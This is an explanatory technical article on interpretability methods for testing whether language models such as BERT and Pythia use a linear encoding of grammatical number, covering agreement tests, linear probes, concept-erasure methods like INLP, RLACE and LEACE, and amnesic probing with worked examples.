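# Testing whether language models use a linear encoding of grammatical number

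## Subject-verb agreement and what a probe can show

A language model computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill a gap in a text or to come next. To do this, it turns the text into vectors, long ordered lists of numbers. For about a decade, researchers have trained small classifiers on these vectors to find out what information they contain. A classifier given only a noun's vector can identify the noun's grammatical number (singular or plural) almost without error. This does not show that the model uses that information to choose between "is" and "are" after the noun. To test that, researchers have to change the vectors while the model is running and see whether its verb predictions change.

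### Agreement, attractors and redundant cues

A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its third-person subject, so "The key is on the table" is grammatical and "The key are on the table" is not. Because the subject is right next to the verb here, the rule "match the nearest noun" works as well as the rule "match the subject". The two rules give different verbs in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the nearest noun is singular and the subject is plural. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. The name comes from a mistake that people also make, since speakers sometimes say "the keys to the cabinet is".

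Words other than the subject may also show its number. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) uses sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy" and "The author that admires the teachers is happy". In the first, only "author" shows that the subject is singular. In the second, "admires" also agrees with "author", so a reader who missed the noun could still work out its number. Redundant cues like this are a problem for anyone who wants to remove number from a model at the noun, since the same information can still reach the main verb from another word.

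### Where the model keeps its vectors

Models process text as tokens. Most common words are single tokens, and other words are split into pieces. Experimenters usually use only nouns and verbs that are one token each. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every vector, mixing in information from other positions in the sentence. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The base version of BERT, the 2018 Google model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers and 768 values in each hidden state. Pythia-1b, the main model studied in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), has 16 layers and 2,048 values.

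BERT is a masked model. The experimenter replaces the verb with a blank symbol, and BERT uses the words on both sides to predict the verb at that position. Left-to-right models, which include the GPT family and Pythia, process only the preceding words and predict the verb from the hidden state of the last token before it. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, that token is "cabinet". The verb's position in BERT therefore starts with no information about number, whereas a left-to-right model often has to predict the verb from the attractor's position, where the attractor's own number is also present. Words after the verb can complicate tests of BERT by revealing the verb's number, as "a doctor" does after "is".

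### The test and how to read its score

The behavioural test compares two probabilities. For "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the model passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and accuracy is the share of test sentences it passes. The test ignores all other words, so a model can pass even if it gives "were" a much higher probability than either form. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) criticised such tests for relying on a few hand-chosen verbs. It found that models put most of their probability on correctly inflected verbs but still did poorly on verbs that were unlikely in context. This limitation hardly matters for an experiment on "is" and "are", though it would matter for a claim that a model has mastered agreement in general.

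An intervention can reveal damage only in a model that does well on the test to begin with. That condition was in doubt in 2016 but is easy to meet now. BERT performed near-perfectly in tests by Yoav Goldberg in 2019, with no noticeable loss when sentences had several attractors, according to a review by Millière (2024), *Language Models as Models of Language*. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites a mean score of 95.8% across European languages for models with only 125 million parameters, where guessing gives 50%. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) says that people now almost take grammatical output for granted, but that models still make agreement errors in complicated structures that people also find hard.

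Suppose a model chooses the right verb form in nearly all of 100 test sentences, half of them with singular subjects. An intervention then changes some hidden states partway through the computation, and the model continues from there. If the change erases number, and no other word indicates it, the model can no longer match the verb to the subject. It might use "is" everywhere or mix "is" and "are" without any pattern, but in both cases it gets about 50 sentences right. If the change swaps singular and plural, the model uses "is" where "are" belongs and vice versa, and the score falls toward 0. Hao and Linzen likewise take a fall to about 0% to mean that they have encoded the opposite number, and a fall to about 50% to mean that they have erased number, with no evidence of a reversal.

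The reading of 0% accuracy is much more secure than the reading of 50%, because general damage to the model could also push accuracy to 50%, but being wrong nearly every time requires a systematic effect. An average of 50% can also come from a mixture of effects. If an intervention reversed the verb's number in half of the sentences and did nothing in the other half (those with a redundant cue, say), the mean would be 50% even though the model had not lost number in any sentence. It is therefore useful to split the score by sentence type and by whether the subject is singular or plural. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found an asymmetry between singular and plural in three LLMs, which suggests that singular may be the default. A model that used the singular whenever number information was missing would score 100% on singular subjects and 0%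 on plural ones, and the overall figure of 50% would not show this difference.

The 50% mark also depends on balanced data. If 68% of the subjects in a test set are singular, always answering "is" scores 68%, so accuracy should fall to 68% once the information about number is removed.

### Natural sentences and templates

The 68% figure comes from a dataset that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) built for *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They collected about 1.35 million present-tense sentences from Wikipedia and cut each one off before the verb to test LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word. Such data contains the constructions and vocabulary people actually use, but most of the sentences are easy. A baseline network trained on the nouns alone predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time. On sentences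 where the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a similar baseline got 40 to 46% wrong.

A good overall score on natural text shows rather little about grammar, so the hard cases have to be scored separately. When Linzen and colleagues did this, the network they had trained specifically to predict number made errors on 0.83% of sentences overall but on 17.6% of those with four attractors. Their ordinary language model had an error rate of 6.78% overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Natural sentences also contain non-grammatical hints. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", one of the team's own examples, only people can eat, so the verb's meaning identifies the subject.

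Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, instead built about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. A template fixes the construction, a program fills the slots from short word lists, and the two sentences in a pair differ only in the form of one verb. Every agreement template with two nouns comes in all four combinations of singular and plural, so the data are balanced by design. Separate word lists for people and things keep out sentences such as "the apple laughs". To check whether word sequences still hinted at the correct verb, Marvin and Linzen ran a model that only counts sequences of up to five words. It scored 50% whenever a phrase or clause separated subject and verb, which is the chance score expected if those sequences give no hint.

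Having all four combinations makes errors much easier to interpret. These are the results for sentences in which a relative clause with its own subject comes before the main verb:

| Main subject | Noun in the clause | Example | LSTM accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | The author that the minister likes laughs | 83% | 96% |
| Singular | Plural | The author that the ministers like laughs | 51% | 90% |
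| Plural | Singular | The authors that the minister likes laugh | 18% | 77% |
| Plural | Plural | The authors that the ministers like laugh | 50% | 80% |

Without any intervention, this LSTM got 82% of the sentences in the third row wrong, because the attractor and a general preference for singular verbs both favored the wrong verb form. It also got 50% wrong in the fourth row, which has no attractor. A reader who saw only scores like these after an intervention could mistake the first for a reversal of the encoded number and the second for its removal. Each row therefore needs a score from before the intervention for comparison.

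Template sentences cover a narrow range of language. The set has ten nouns for main subjects that refer to people, including "author", "pilot" and "surgeon". Accuracy also varied by verb, even in the simplest sentences. The LSTM got "is" and "are" right every time but "swims" only 60% of the time. Hao and Linzen, who used template sentences, concede that in freer text the verb might depend on things besides a linear encoding of number, such as which words often occur together.

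The intervention studies use both templates and natural text. Hao and Linzen's sentences all have a relative clause between subject and verb. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) test BERT on the Wikipedia sentences, so they compare it with a baseline that always guesses the more common number. Templates seem the better place to start because a clean result there has fewer competing explanations. Testing on natural text then shows whether the result holds there too.

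Recent work tends to use templates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses 400 training pairs, balanced for the number of both nouns. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses zero to three attractors in a row, with 700 pairs for each count and 180 different verbs, which is much more variety than in 2018. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, generating its pairs from grammatically annotated text, and covers subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages.

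### What a linear probe reads

The classifier in these studies is usually a linear probe. For a hidden state h it computes

p(singular | h) = σ(θ·h + b)

Here θ is a vector of the same length as h, so it has 768 weights for BERT. The product θ·h multiplies each value of the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to the sum. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. To train the probe, researchers run the model on sentences labeled for number, store the hidden states, and adjust θ and b to fit the probabilities to the labels, while keeping the model frozen. Geometrically, the probe divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary, with singular on one side and plural on the other, and θ is perpendicular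 to that boundary.

Lasri and colleagues found that a probe could read number almost completely from nouns and visible verbs in every layer of BERT. At a masked verb, the probe gets no information about number from the starting vector, but the information builds up over the first seven layers until almost no uncertainty remains. Number information may be moving from the subject to the verb, but a probe cannot establish this and can mislead in two ways.

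A probe may pick up a correlate of number, or it may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the second possibility in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They took a part-of-speech task with 45 tags and made a second version in which every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. The random tags have no grammatical basis, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. On hidden states from ELMo, a model that predates BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising random tags, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity,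 but in the literature on interventions that word means how far an intervention leaves other properties alone.

The equivalent for number would be to label each noun form by coin flip, so that "author" might count as plural and "pilots" as singular. Ten nouns in a template give twenty forms, which a probe with 768 weights can easily memorise. A simple precaution is to test the probe on nouns missing from its training data, because memorised labels don't help with those.

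*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks remove ambiguity and so barely resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has a single tag in the control task, so the ideal solver would simply memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model, so the score reflects the hidden states as well as the probe. These are fair reasons not to treat the gap between task and control accuracy as an exact measurement. Control tasks are still used as a baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents them as one.

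Control tasks cannot detect the other problem, which is that the hidden state may encode the information just as the probe suggests while the later layers do not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with singular subjects. Number never varied, so it could not contribute to any answer. A probe still recovered subject number from these networks with 76 to 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on both singular and plural subjects. The probe could not have done this by memorising words, because the words that matter for number did not overlap between its training and test data. Much of the signal came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy on the networks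 trained on both singular and plural subjects fell to between 67 and 70%. The probe in this study was not linear, and the networks were small and old even for 2020, but the argument does not depend on either.

The same gap appears in newer models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split the direction of a linear probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, into component features. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to changed up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe was sensitive to changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. A probe's direction can evidently combine features that the model uses with features that it mostly does not.

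A poor probe score also does not prove that a model makes no use of the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model trained to count objects and found hidden states in the middle layers that influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. It also found hidden states in the final layer that had no influence on the answer, although the probe read the count from them accurately.

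A probe can read number at the subject noun in all twelve of BERT's layers, yet when Lasri and colleagues removed it from the noun in layers 9 to 12, BERT chose the correct verb form as often as before. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only a probe can exploit it. Probe accuracy does not distinguish the two. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) examined six other properties of words and phrases and found no correlation between how well a probe read a property and how much removing it harmed BERT's word predictions.

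### Why agreement suits the question

Grammatical number in English has two values, so it is clear what "encode the opposite" means and how to interpret the scores of 50% and 0%. Most other properties that a probe can read would make poor test cases. Part of speech, for example, has 45 values in Hewitt and Liang's task, and none of them is the opposite of "adverb".

Grammar also determines which word the verb must agree with. The experimenter therefore knows in advance that number information has to get from "keys" to the position where the model predicts "are", and can intervene at either position or at any layer in between. Properties like truth and sentiment depend on a whole statement, so nobody can point to a single token where the information starts.

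Finally, a model cannot do the task without using grammatical number. Lasri and colleagues require this for the method, because a model that reliably gets the verb right must then be using number in some form, and the only open question is which encoding it uses. This holds as long as the test data are balanced and contain no other cues to the right verb. A model that gets "The author that admires the teachers is happy" right has used number, but it may have got the number from "admires" rather than from "author".

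## Finding the directions that encode number

A hidden state has hundreds of values, and grammatical number may not be encoded in any single one. To change number without changing the rest of the vector, an experimenter first has to find the directions along which singular and plural differ. These directions span the number subspace. The methods below all start from the same data, hidden states from one layer, each labeled "singular" or "plural", but they can differ greatly in how many directions they find.

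### Measuring a hidden state along a direction

A direction is a vector b of length 1, and the coordinate of a hidden state h along it is the product λ = h·b. Take a hidden state with only two values, h = (3, 1), and the direction b = (0.6, 0.8). Then

λ = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

The part of h that lies along b is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a coordinate of 0 along b. This subtraction is called an orthogonal projection. For a vector θ of any length, the matrix that carries it out is

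I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. A subspace spanned by k perpendicular directions gives each hidden state k coordinates, λ₁ to λₖ.

The sign of a coordinate does not always indicate number. If singular states average 6 along b and plural states average 2, the boundary lies near 4, so h = (3, 1) is on the plural side even though its coordinate, 2.6, is positive. Hao and Linzen assume that −λ encodes the opposite number from λ, which requires the two groups to lie on opposite sides of zero. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes a possible singular default, which is a reason to be cautious about this assumption. If a model marks plural and treats singular as the absence of a mark, it does not encode singular as the negative of plural.

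### One probe or two averages

The simplest way to get a direction is to train one linear probe until its loss stops improving, then divide its weight vector θ by its length. The alternative needs no training. The experimenter averages the singular states, averages the plural states, and subtracts:

d = μ_singular − μ_plural

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call their method mean projection. It computes d and projects it out of every state only once.

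The two directions can differ considerably, as in a small dataset from *LEACE* (2023). With its labels renamed for number, the dataset has two singular states, (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and two plural states, (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The first value is unrelated to number, since each group contains one 1 and one −1. The second value is the first value plus 1 for singular states and minus 1 for plural states. The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so d = (0, 2).

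A probe that separates the groups by the widest margin has weights proportional to (−1, 1). It subtracts the first value from the second, which cancels the irrelevant variation and leaves exactly 1 for singular and −1 for plural. This direction works very well for reading number but poorly for removing it. Projecting it out moves the singular states to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) and the plural states to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The singular mean is still higher, and a new probe can classify three of the four states correctly. Projecting out d instead makes the groups identical, with one state at (1, 0) and one at (−1, 0) in each.

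Probes also leave much of the data unused. Haghighatkhah and colleagues analyse support vector machines, linear classifiers that put the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between two groups. When the groups are separable, only the states on the outside of each group affect that boundary. A mean uses every state, though a few extreme ones can skew it.

Mean differences may also be more stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared the directions that each method gave on two halves of the same data. For English text and last-token states in one model, agreement was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. The concepts did not include number. The comparison also somewhat favours mean differences, because the researchers chose the layers where mean differences agreed best.

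In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced the hidden states to a few informative dimensions, then classified answers as correct or incorrect by which group's mean was closer. Across nine models, this came within 0.02 of a trained probe on AUC, a score for how often a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Correctness is surely a messier property than number, so I expect means to work at least as well for number.

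### Repeating the probe

Ravfogel's group dealt with the information that one probe leaves behind by training more probes. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. The experimenter supplies the labelled states and a maximum number of rounds, sets P = I, and repeats this loop:

1. Train a linear probe on the projected states Ph and take its weight vector θ.
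2. Replace P with (I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖²)P.
3. Apply the new P to the original states and go back to step 1.

The loop ends when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common label, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. It outputs the matrix P and the list of weight vectors, which form a basis for the subspace once each is scaled to length 1.

Each new weight vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so every round removes exactly one new dimension. They are orthogonal because training changes θ only by adding multiples of the training states. After the first projection, those states have no component along the first θ, so a second θ that starts at zero never gains one.

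In the second round on the four states above, INLP finds the direction (1, 1), and projecting it out moves every state to (0, 0). INLP has then removed number, but also the first value, which had nothing to do with number.

Hao and Linzen apply INLP to grammatical number in BERT. They train each probe on a balanced set of 4,000 hidden states and repeat the experiment five times with fresh samples. They choose k, the count of directions, in advance (2, 4 or 8) instead of continuing until probes fail. Their subspace therefore contains directions that are good for reading number, but number may also be readable from what remains outside it.

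### Searching for the direction to remove

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead searched directly for the projection that does the most harm to a probe. The experimenter again supplies labelled states and fixes k, the number of directions to remove. The method, RLACE, then solves

min over θ, max over P of Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, σ(θ·Phᵢ))

Here zᵢ is the number label of state hᵢ, ℓ is the probe's loss, and P ranges over projections that remove k directions. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower the loss and the projection to raise it. Because the projection keeps changing in response to the probe, the probe cannot settle on one direction and leave the others unused.

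Projections are hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes those averages. It alternates between a step on θ that lowers the loss and a step on P that raises it, and after each step on P it moves P back to the nearest matrix in the larger set. The search ends when a probe does about as well as guessing, or after a set number of steps. The output is a matrix close to a true projection that removes k directions. Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the smallest k that raises the loss to its maximum.

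They also solved a simpler version exactly, in which the probe is a linear regression. If the rows of X are the hidden states and z is the list of labels, the best direction to remove is Xᵀz. INLP's first direction is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz, which is generally different. On the four states, with labels of 1 and −1, the first formula gives (0, 4), the direction of the mean difference, and the second gives (−1, 1), the direction of the probe. This also proves that INLP can remove more directions than necessary.

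### Making the means coincide

*LEACE* explains why the mean difference is the right thing to remove. Its main theorem is that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on any convex loss if and only if all the classes have the same mean. Convex losses include the standard ones for training probes.

A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean. If the singular and plural means are the same, the probe's average output is therefore the same for both groups. Under a convex loss, always giving that average does at least as well as giving outputs that vary around it, so no linear probe does better than the best constant guess. Conversely, a probe with zero weights can make the best constant guess, and the gradient of its logistic loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between the means. If the means differ, a small change in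 the weights therefore lowers the loss below that of the constant guess.

Mean projection satisfies this condition after one step, but it may change the states more than it needs to. The LEACE method finds the smallest change, measured as the average squared distance between the old and new states. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

The experimenter computes μ, the mean of all the states, and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how their values vary together. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions and their values are uncorrelated, and W⁺ reverses it. Q projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the label. The calculation has three steps:

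1. Subtract μ from the hidden state and whiten the result.
2. Keep only the part that covaries with number.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract this part from the original state.

There is no loop and no stopping rule. The output is a function that the experimenter can apply to new states without knowing their labels. With two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

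LEACE therefore moves each state along the mean difference d, as mean projection does, but Σ⁻¹d determines how far. In the four-state example, Σ⁻¹d points along (−1, 1), the same direction as the probe, so how far a state moves depends on its position along that direction.

These are the results of all five methods on the four states:

| Method | Directions removed | New position of (1, 2) | Mean squared change | Best accuracy of a new linear probe |
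|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 75% |
| INLP | 2 | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Mean projection | 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 50% |
| RLACE with k = 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 50% |

Mean projection sets the second value to 0. LEACE sets it equal to the first value, which restores the part of the second value that was unrelated to number.

The guarantee applies exactly to the data used to compute the means, and only approximately to new sentences. It also covers loss, not accuracy. Suppose four singular states have coordinates 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four plural states have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both means are 0, yet guessing "singular" for positive coordinates and "plural" for negative ones gets six of the eight right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUC has the same problem, because a linear score can still tend to rank one class above the other when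 the means are equal. These cases depend on lopsided distributions within the groups, so checking for outliers is worthwhile before relying on the means.

A non-linear classifier may still find a lot of information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from word vectors and then trained a small neural network to recover it. The network scored 81.6% after mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they could in principle recover information that a linear probe cannot.

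### Why the number of directions says little about the model

Two classes have only one difference between their means, and subtracting along that direction makes the means equal. By the theorem, no linear classifier can then achieve a lower loss than the best constant prediction. This holds for any model and any two-valued property. A property with n values needs at most n − 1 directions, because n means have at most n − 1 independent differences.

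INLP often needs many more because probe weights usually tilt away from the mean difference to cancel other variation, as in the four-state example. Each projection then removes only part of the difference between the means, and the next probe can use the rest. This can repeat many times in a hidden state with hundreds of correlated values.

Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier recovered gender with 99.3% accuracy before any removal and 99.0% after INLP removed one direction. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to bring accuracy down to 53.5%, the level of guessing, while RLACE had to remove only one. For part of speech with 18 tags, *LEACE* reports that its method removed 17 dimensions from BERT's states, while INLP removed 360 and a classifier still did better than guessing afterwards.

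In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues took INLP's long list of directions as evidence that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of dimensions, but their 2022 results contradict this. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also tested whether INLP's later rounds removed subtler traces of gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, the vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections raised it almost as much, to 0.478 on average, so the improvement apparently came from reducing the number of dimensions, regardless of what the removed ones encoded.

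Removing number successfully by projecting out one direction also does not show that a model uses only one dimension to encode it. Suppose a model stores number twice, with singular as (1, 1) and plural as (−1, −1), and different later components read the two values. The model uses two dimensions, but projecting out the direction (1, 1) sets both values to zero because they always vary together.

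Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, used LEACE to find a subspace for verb number in language models. The subspace had to be one-dimensional because the contrast was only between singular and plural, but it contained a large share of the models' information about verb number. They measured this information using the models' own word probabilities, not a separate probe.

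Hao and Linzen's finding that larger values of k, the number of probe directions, had larger effects on BERT's verbs also needs careful interpretation. BERT could use several dimensions for number, but it could equally be that one probe direction captures only part of the mean difference and eight capture more of it. Interventions trained on the model's behaviour address the question more directly. Cho and colleagues, for example, distinguish the dimensions that help a classifier from those that change the model's predictions when altered.

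### Choosing the training vectors

All these methods find whatever distinguishes the two sets of hidden states, so the choice of states matters at least as much as the choice of method. The first decision is which token to take the states from, because number may be encoded differently at the subject noun and at the verb. Hao and Linzen found that directions from BERT's subject position had no effect on the verb in layers 10 to 12. When they trained INLP on states from the masked verb's position instead, the intervention worked at layer 12. An intervention can therefore fail because the directions came from the wrong position.

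In left-to-right models, the natural position to use is the last token before the verb. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses it in six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B. Half of its prompts begin with "In the past," so that tense varies as well as number. Some prompts have a deliberately ungrammatical word order, such as "There key near the boxes".

The labels also need to be balanced, because otherwise a probe can lower its loss just by favouring the more common number. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) point out in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that imbalance is a much bigger problem for INLP than for mean projection, which averages each class separately. The smaller class still gives a noisier average, so balancing the data helps mean projection too.

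Vocabulary can correlate with number even when the labels are balanced. Guerner and colleagues give an invented example in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural, so the verb determines the number. Suppose one value of the hidden state encodes number and another encodes the choice of verb, each as 1 or −1. The mean difference is then (2, 2), halfway between the number and verb directions, and projecting it out damages the model's information about verb choice. Even a perfect algorithm would do this, because the two properties always vary together in the data. Using every noun and verb equally often in both forms removes the correlation.

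Natural text rarely allows that, so experimenters need a way to measure the problem. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trains a number probe on Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences and adds a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. The control labels depend only on the last word before the verb, not on the subject's number.

Attractors cause a similar problem. In most natural sentences, the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject, either because it is the subject or by coincidence. Suppose one value at the last token encodes the subject's number and a second encodes the nearest noun's number, each as 1 for singular or −1 for plural. If the two agree in 80% of the training sentences, the mean for singular subjects is (1, 0.6) and the mean for plural subjects is (−1, −0.6). The difference between the means points partly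 along the second value, so an intervention in that direction would change both. If all four combinations of subject and noun number are equally common, the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference points only along the value for the subject's number.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses templates that produce sentences in pairs differing only in the subject's number, such as "The key near the cabinets" and "The keys near the cabinets". The difference between the group means is then the average difference within pairs. Whatever the hidden states encode about "cabinets" alone cancels out, leaving the effect of changing "key" to "keys".

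## Removing number and measuring the damage

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a number subspace is to delete it while the model runs and check whether the model makes more verb agreement errors. In the example with b = (0.6, 0.8), the remaining layers would receive (1.44, −1.08) instead of h = (3, 1). If nothing changes, the model either did not use this coordinate or could get the same information elsewhere.

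### How amnesic probing works

Elazar and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure for any labelled property, which they call amnesic probing. It has five steps:

1. Collect labelled hidden states from one layer and train a linear probe on them. If the probe does no better than always guessing the most common label, stop, because there is nothing to remove.
2. Run INLP on the same states to get a projection matrix P, adding rounds until a new probe scores within one percentage point of that guess.
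3. Run the model on test sentences, replace each hidden state h in that layer with Ph, and let the model finish.
4. Compare the model's predictions with those it made before the change.
5. Repeat the comparison with two controls, to find out whether the damage comes from losing the property or from something else.

The study tested BERT on six properties: coarse part-of-speech tags, fine part-of-speech tags, each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (its dependency label), named-entity labels such as "person", whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. Grammatical number was not among them, so the results are evidence about the method but not about agreement.

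In the main experiment, BERT could see every word it had to predict, so the task was mostly to copy its input, and it got 94% of words right. The projection came after the last layer, just before BERT turns hidden states into word probabilities.

### What the controls rule out

Deleting several hundred of BERT's 768 dimensions would hurt performance on almost any task. The random control therefore deletes just as many directions, chosen at random. Harm from the targeted removal is evidence that BERT uses the property only if it exceeds the harm from the random one.

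The other control restores the lost label. The experimenter appends 32 values to each altered hidden state, with a different set of values for each label, then trains only the part of the model that follows. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the projection also deleted something else that BERT uses.

The labels and extra training help even an undamaged model, so recovery is easy to overrate. When Elazar and colleagues applied both to the original hidden states, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above BERT's normal 94%. Full recovery therefore means reaching about 97 or 98%. Elazar and colleagues also acknowledge that the projection may have removed unrelated properties even when accuracy recovers, since BERT might use the label to compensate for their loss.

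Both controls are useful only if the projection removed the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that deleting a single probe direction usually fails to remove it. The experiments used small networks and fine-tuned language models on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang deleted one direction and trained a new probe on the altered states. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

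Suppose a hidden state stores a property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first value. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the later layers read the first value, the model fails even though the state still contains y. If they read the second value, the model succeeds, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model does not use y.

When Jiang used INLP to delete all the directions that a probe could find, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task. Deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered accuracy by less than 3%. In one model, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting the whole subspace removed nearly all of it.

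Deleting a random direction can also be a weak control, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and deleting one along which they hardly vary does little harm. Jiang therefore also tested deleting random directions along which the variation was within 20% of that along the probe's direction. This reduced accuracy by at most 0.4% in all 32 cases, so the amount of variation did not explain the damage from deleting the probe's direction in those cases.

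### What BERT lost in the original study

These are the results for visible words. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1% for the first three properties and 94.0% for the others, which came from a different dataset.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | After returning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
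| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while random removal cut it only to 56.5%. Removing phrase boundary information raised accuracy slightly, even though a probe could predict the boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common label.

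Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero, with a p-value of 0.87. Six data points are too few to reliably reveal anything but a very strong relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation because they are a clear case of information that a probe can extract but that BERT does not need at that layer.

The dependency result is much less informative. Removing 738 directions took so much information out of BERT that accuracy fell to 12.3% even in the random control, and returning the labels restored accuracy to only 73.8%. The result for coarse part of speech is better evidence, because random removal lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and targeted removal lowered it by 32. Elazar and colleagues do not rank the properties by importance, because they removed a different number of directions for each.

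They also ran the test with masked words, which BERT had to infer from context. Its normal accuracy on these was about 57%. Removing coarse part of speech lowered it to 33%, while random removal lowered it to 55%. In this test, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends.

Removing coarse part of speech cut BERT's accuracy on masked conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on masked nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. We would expect these mistakes from a model that has lost information about which part of speech belongs in a gap. If number were removed instead, the equivalent mistake would be to predict the right verb with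 the wrong ending.

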